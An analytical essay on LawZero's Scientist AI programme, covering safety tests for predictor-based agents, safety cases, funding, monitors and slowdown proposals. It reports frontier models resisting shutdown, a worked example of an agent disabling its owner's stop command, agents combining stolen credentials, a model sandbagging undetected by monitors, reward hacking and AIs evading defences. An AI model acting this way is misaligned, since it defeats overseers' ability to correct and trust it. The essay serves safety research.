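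Good average accuracy doesn't show that the predictor's estimates are reliable in situations created by the agent's own actions. Researchers could test this in a simulated company by checking the predictor's calibration after the agent had taken 10, 100 and 1,000 actions. If calibration got worse, the results would suggest how long the agent could safely work before people inspected or reset the system.

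Tests would also have to cover several copies of the agent acting together. Copies share the same errors, and they can combine actions that look harmless on their own, as OpenAI's agents did with stolen credentials in the Hugging Face attack.

A test could place 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of the agent in the same simulated company and measure harm per task. If harm per task rose with the number of copies, the developer would need a limit for the group as well as for each copy.

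### Correction and shutdown

Ordinary language models already give some cause for concern here. A 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that unfinished tasks lead some frontier models to resist shutdown.

An agent built from an honest predictor could resist shutdown without any wish to survive. Suppose that patching one server first has an 80% chance of closing the hole, after accounting for a 10% chance that the owner stops the work halfway. If the agent disabled the owner's stop command before starting, the chance of success would rise to about 89%. An honest predictor would output that higher probability, and the scaffold would choose to disable the command unless its list of harms included interfering with it.

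Developers can add this harm to the list and put the stop command in code that the agent can't reach. To test the agent, they could send stop commands and new goals at random points in long tasks, especially just before the end, while leaving it an easy way to avoid them. They should also look for subtler evasion, such as rushing to finish before a scheduled check or handing unfinished work to another agent.

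### Doing useful work

These safeguards would make the agent less useful. For example, if the harm limit wrongly blocks 0.5% of safe steps, it will interrupt about 39% of 100-step tasks. People may then prefer ordinary agents.

A fair test would give both kinds of agent the same long tasks, computing power and permissions, then compare how many tasks they finish, how often they need help and how much harm they cause. The ordinary agent should have the best available monitor, since a customer could buy that combination instead. The new agent should use the same settings as in its safety tests. Otherwise, a developer could demonstrate safety with a search over ten plans and good performance with a search over 10,000.

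### What a safety case would contain

Engineers would combine these results in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as carmaking and healthcare later adopted them.

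*Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes four arguments that an AI system is safe and illustrates three of them with someone who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if that person is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or isn't the kind of person who steals (trustworthiness). The fourth argument, deference, is that a credible AI adviser has judged the system safe.

A safety case for an agent designed for difficult work can't rely much on showing that the agent is unable to cause harm. It would rely mainly on control, through the limits in the agent's scaffold. But the scaffold applies those limits using the predictor's estimates, so the control argument depends on deference to the predictor. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found no well-established methods for supporting control, trustworthiness or deference arguments.

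*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works out a detailed case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case treats harm through the company's product code separately from other harm. It sets out the claims, what each step of the argument depends on, the evidence, and the "defeaters" that could undo a claim. It argues only that RobotCorp could show the agent is safe to deploy once it has the necessary controls and evidence, which helps managers decide whether to fund more work. Today, nobody could justify a stronger claim for an agent built from a predictor.

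Part of a case for the shop's agent might look like this:

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over a year and 1,000 tasks, the agent has less than a 1% chance of leaking customer data |
| Conditions | The scaffold compares at most 100 plans per task, only one copy runs, and the agent can't edit the incident log |
| Argument | The agent could leak data through a patch or through another action, and the combined risk is below 1% |
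| Evidence | Results from the tests of search, unfamiliar situations and shutdown |
| Defeaters | The predictor can't recognise some kind of back door, or the test tasks were easier than real ones |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes direct claims of safety from claims that hold only under certain constraints. The shop's claim is of the second kind, so its constraints matter as much as the 1% figure.

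The developer would struggle to support that figure through testing alone, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 realistic test tasks without a leak. The developer would also need protection that doesn't depend on the predictor, such as blocking the agent's access to the customer database.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* says developers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. The developers of the shop's agent would have to revise the case whenever they retrained the predictor or added another copy. If they raised the number of plans from 100 to 10,000, they would have to repeat the search tests, even if the predictor stayed the same.

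## Can the later stage arrive in time, and does the earlier one help it?

Collecting the evidence for a safety case could take years, while ordinary agents are improving quickly. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by December the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and in *AI #192* thezvi thought it looked like a large improvement, though nobody outside Google could use it yet. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that an Anthropic co-founder thinks AI could be improving itself without humans as early as 2027.

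LawZero hopes to demonstrate its first products in that same year, and Be Giant reports that they will first be used as a guardrail. A monitor is too late if agents can already get past every check on them. An agent built from the predictor would come later still, and it may be too late if companies have handed their research to ordinary agents by then, because those agents could improve too fast for LawZero to catch up.

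### LawZero's money and computing power

LawZero launched in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. The figure was still about $35 million when Wiblin interviewed Bengio in April 2026, whereas training a frontier-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

Two governments have since committed money to LawZero. In February 2026, Canada and Germany named its work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments would provide up to C$300 million. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), published in October, put the commitment at more than $200 million, presumably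 in US dollars, and mentioned "a plan to secure billions more".

The new money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which LawZero will set up with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. LawZero's announcement gives no figures for staff or computing power, so outsiders can't tell from it how large a model LawZero could train.

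The commitment from Canada and Germany is large for a non-profit but small by the standards of a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day, according to thezvi's *AI #190*. The commitment is worth a little over one day of that revenue. Anthropic also arranged $63 billion of debt to pay for Google's AI chips, about 300 times the size of the commitment. Even if "billions" means only two billion US dollars, LawZero has about a tenth of what it needs.

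LawZero wouldn't need to raise the rest if a company that already had the computing power adopted its method. Most of the delay would then come from persuading that company, and small experiments might be enough to do that. In the Wiblin interview, Bengio himself asked what would happen if the work didn't come fast enough, and answered that the stakes justify trying even without a guarantee of success. That is a good reason to fund LawZero, but not a reason to expect the work to finish in time.

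### Why tool AIs tend to become agents

Money aside, a system that only predicts might lose to agents because it is less useful. The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known version of this objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which has two main arguments.

His first argument is economic. A tool's answers have no effect until a person acts on them, so people slow the system down. If a task takes 1,000 steps and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. A company that lets the system act for itself avoids this delay, and its competitors then have a reason to do the same.

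His second argument is that agents are better at learning. A system that can learn which actions to take can also learn which data to collect, how long to think about a problem, and when to consult a database or run a program. Making a system more agentic would therefore improve even its predictions.

To see why choosing the data helps, suppose the shop's server crashes above some number of simultaneous visitors, and this limit has 1,024 possible values. An agent that chooses how many visitors to simulate can halve the range with every test and find the limit in 10 tests. A system that only watches visitor numbers vary at random has to wait until it has seen both the highest number that works and the lowest that fails. This takes about 1,500 observations on average if every number from 1 to 1,024 is equally likely.

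*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't work out what causes what without acting or making assumptions about causes. If two things occur together, either could cause the other, or a third could cause both. According to this argument, Bengio's team will always be behind companies that let their AI explore.

A reader replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that a system relying on such assumptions would only index human knowledge, and so wouldn't be a scientist.

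The critic is right that someone has to intervene, but the learning system doesn't have to do so itself. A medical trial assigns treatments at random, and anyone who reads the results can learn the treatment's effects. A predictor could learn the same way from published experiments and from records of other agents' actions. It would be at a disadvantage when nobody had yet run the experiment it needed.

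The second stage of Bengio's programme partly answers both of Gwern's arguments. An agent built from the predictor can act without waiting for a person, and its scaffold can choose informative experiments. But an ordinary agent can practise a task millions of times during training, with rewards that directly strengthen whatever works. The predictor's training rules this out, and nobody knows how much less capable that makes the resulting agent.

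### Could understanding causes make up the difference?

Bengio believes that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because models that learn the causes behind their data generalise better to unfamiliar situations. Suppose the shop's server has crashed during every big sale. If a news story sends as many visitors to the site on an ordinary day, a model that has learned only the association between sales and crashes will expect no trouble, while one that has learned that heavy traffic causes the crashes will predict another.

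The principle is sound, but there is no published evidence that it gives Scientist AI an advantage, since LawZero has released no comparison with ordinary models. Such a comparison would have to show that the new training method finds causes more reliably than ordinary training, and that this helps on long tasks, where ordinary agents benefit from practice. Both sides of the dispute agree that causal knowledge is valuable but disagree about whether explaining data or acting in the world is the more efficient way to get it.

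Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably invest more in the method if it made models more capable. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. He has since published the mathematics for the predictor, so if companies still showed little interest, that would now be somewhat stronger evidence against his claim. It would still be weak evidence, because a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to a new method and failed would fall behind its main competitor.

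Wiblin suggested that a company already losing the race would have more reason to take the risk. Bengio found this plausible but was more interested in countries. He thinks middle powers such as Canada, Britain and Australia could overtake the leading companies by specialising in safety. Canada and Germany already describe their funding partly as a way to gain technological sovereignty. A government that wants a system it controls might accept one that is less capable than the best commercial agent. The new agent may therefore find its first users without having to outcompete commercial agents on the open market.

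### What the monitor could contribute to the agent

LawZero's plan puts the guardrail first, partly because a predictor can be useful as a guardrail fairly early. A working guardrail could also help the agent stage, although most of the ways it could help are inferences rather than LawZero's own claims.

A guardrail with a good public record would probably make it easier to raise the billions that a frontier-scale predictor needs, because funders can judge whether a product stopped harmful actions even if they can't judge a theorem. Customers might also pay for the guardrail.

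A deployed guardrail would produce many records of proposed actions and their outcomes. Bengio wants to train the predictor on this kind of record so that an agent can use it. But the records would have a large gap, because they wouldn't show what blocked actions would have done. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,000 actions with an average estimated risk of 10%. If those estimates are accurate, about 100 would have caused harm, but the records would look the same if the true number were zero or 500. Developers could fill part of the gap by running some of the blocked actions in a simulated copy of the system.

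Years of accurate risk estimates would be evidence that the predictor does not skew its answers. But those estimates would cover plans that other agents proposed, and a scaffold searching for the best plan would need estimates for different plans.

How much the earlier stage helps the later one depends on how the guardrail is built. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* welcomes the plan to fine-tune a language model to suggest what might go wrong with a request, but concludes that the longer-term plan can't work. A fine-tuned guardrail could succeed just because the original model already knew a lot about computer security, and we would learn nothing from that about training a predictor from scratch. LawZero could learn more by training a small predictor from scratch, having it score the same actions as the fine-tuned guardrail, and comparing their estimates.

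### How a monitor could get in the way

A good monitor could also make it easier to deploy untrusted agents. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said that even people working on safety inside AI companies contribute "in some ways" to a dangerous race. That concern also applies to LawZero's guardrail, though he was not talking about it. Be Giant names Claude and Gemini as examples of systems the guardrail would monitor, and a reliable guardrail would make both more attractive to cautious customers.

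Greater use of agents can cancel out the benefit of a guardrail. If a guardrail prevents 90% of the harm per task, but companies respond by giving agents 20 times as many tasks, total harm doubles.

A monitor has already helped bring an agent back into use. OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model, built a better monitor, and then restored access. The model was probably safer with the new monitor than before the pause, but without that monitor OpenAI might not have restored access.

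On the other hand, companies deploy many agents with only weak monitoring, and a better guardrail would be a clear improvement there. The overall effect depends on how often the lack of a good monitor holds a company back. Until the summer of 2026, one could argue this almost never happened, but OpenAI's pauses suggest it sometimes does.

Monitoring could also take staff away from the agent stage. Bengio told CBS News that LawZero has moved its research towards shorter-term goals because he now expects things to go wrong sooner. He described the aim as showing that a different way of training AI doesn't lead almost systematically to reward hacking, where a system cheats to get a high score instead of doing what people asked. That doesn't necessarily mean more work on monitors, and since reward hacking is mainly a problem for agents, the new goals could help the later stage. But a small organisation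 with customers to support would have fewer people to spare for that stage, and Bengio says LawZero lacks people and time.

Bengio doesn't think monitoring can be enough by itself. In *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he calls cybersecurity and human monitoring necessary, but says that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, some AIs will almost certainly be smart enough to get through our defences. An AI might do this without breaking any security system, for instance by persuading a person to act for it.

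He compared current methods to putting speed detectors on a highway while rewarding drivers for arriving early. Drivers slow down only near the detectors, and clever drivers might hack them. If he is right, monitors help the later stage mainly by allowing more time to develop it, and that time runs out as agents improve.

### Helping with safety research

A predictor could also help people do research, including research on AI safety. LawZero (2025) mentioned scientific research and drug discovery as uses when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. In its 2026 announcement, it added that Scientist AI should help people understand the risks of AI and how to avoid them.

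For example, a team choosing between two training methods could ask the predictor how likely each one is to produce a model that hides its mistakes. The predictor would give a probability for each and the hypotheses behind it, and could suggest an experiment to test the most important one. The team would run the experiment and decide what to build. This use doesn't need a scaffold that acts or a safety proof for agents, so it could begin well before the agent stage.

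Research assistance also bears on Bengio's most urgent request. In the Wiblin interview, he asked AI companies not to use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation of AI, and called doing so a "crazy, dangerous bet". Today's models often detect when people are testing them, so a model that seems honest may be behaving that way only for the test. He wants the companies to set a very high bar before they let any AI design its successor.

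OpenAI's sandbagging tests support his concern. When Astra was told to secretly do badly on coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors caught almost none of the tasks where it did so. An AI that wanted to sabotage safety research could similarly run a weak experiment or deliberately overlook a flaw. A predictor without goals would have no motive to do this, but it could still be wrong, and a mistake about how to train the next model could affect everything built on that model.

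The difficulty is that a predictor speeds up only part of a project. Suppose judging ideas and planning experiments takes 30% of the project's time, and building and running the experiments takes the other 70%. A predictor that made the first part instantaneous would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast. An agent that also wrote the code and ran the experiments could speed up both parts, so companies would still have a strong reason to use one.

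The predictor might even recommend building an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the predictor's answer could include building an agent to do it. An honest answer to "What is the fastest way to make progress on AI safety?" could be the same. The predictor wouldn't need a goal to give that answer, and readers would have to notice that they had asked only about speed.

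### What would a slowdown change?

Bengio no longer relies on LawZero catching up with AI companies if they continue at their present pace. In autumn 2026 he told CBS News that the urgent task is to stop advancing towards more capable systems that nobody is sure how to control, starting with the computing power used to train them. He left open how best to slow down.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* calls for developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. Governments would license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and require liability insurance. Developers would monitor and report every security incident.

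Rules like these would weaken the competitive objection, because an agent built from a predictor would only have to beat agents that had passed the same test. But LawZero's agent would have to pass it too. LawZero has not published a safety proof for its agent, so at present it might struggle to get a licence to deploy one.

How long a slowdown would last matters a great deal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by one year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI that improves AI. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that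 making the risks very small would take many years.

A year is probably enough time for LawZero to show whether its first products work, but it seems unlikely to be enough to raise billions, train a frontier-scale predictor, build an agent from it and assemble a safety case.

Moving computing power could help LawZero's approach more directly than the delay would. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. That seven-point rise would be worth about $4.4 billion of Anthropic's $63 billion chip deal, which is the scale of funding Bengio says a frontier model needs. A company could use the added computing power to train a predictor, but the proposal would not require it to.

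A complete halt to training could have the opposite effect. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal that, for about ten years, chipmakers stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. Existing agents would stay at about their current level, and monitors made from existing models would have longer to mature. But unless the rules made an exception, LawZero couldn't train a frontier-scale predictor either.

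None of this is close to happening. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Lifland quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Bengio doesn't expect enough regulation in time, which is one reason he has urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies.

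### Misuse and concentration of power

Even if both stages worked, people could still use the systems to do harm. Bengio told Wiblin that his guarantee covers an AI doing something bad "of its own accord", but not bad people using it for something bad. He now thinks a worldwide dictatorship that relies on AI may be more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent that loss.

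A guardrail can prevent some misuse. For example, it can block the answer if a customer asks a company's model for help with a biological weapon. But whoever controls the scaffold can remove the guardrail or change its list of harms. Bengio warns that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could tell an agent to "fend for yourself".

A government could also write a list of harms that served its own interests. If the list included "a protest takes place in the capital", an honest and well-calibrated predictor would help prevent protests. Better predictions would make this guardrail more effective, and its code would be just as easy to inspect.

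Bengio therefore wants a coalition of countries, starting with democracies, to develop advanced AI together, promise never to use it to dominate others, and share the benefits. He thinks a diverse coalition is less vulnerable to one bad member than a single company or government is.

This depends on how the members share control. If ten countries each had a complete copy of the system and a 1% chance per year of removing the guardrail, the chance that at least one of them removed it would be almost 10% per year. If a majority of members had to approve any change to the harms or the limits, one bad member couldn't make the change alone. The members would also need a way to check that the code running was the code they had approved. Bengio calls for more research on this kind of verification. Treaties between countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, would need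 it too.
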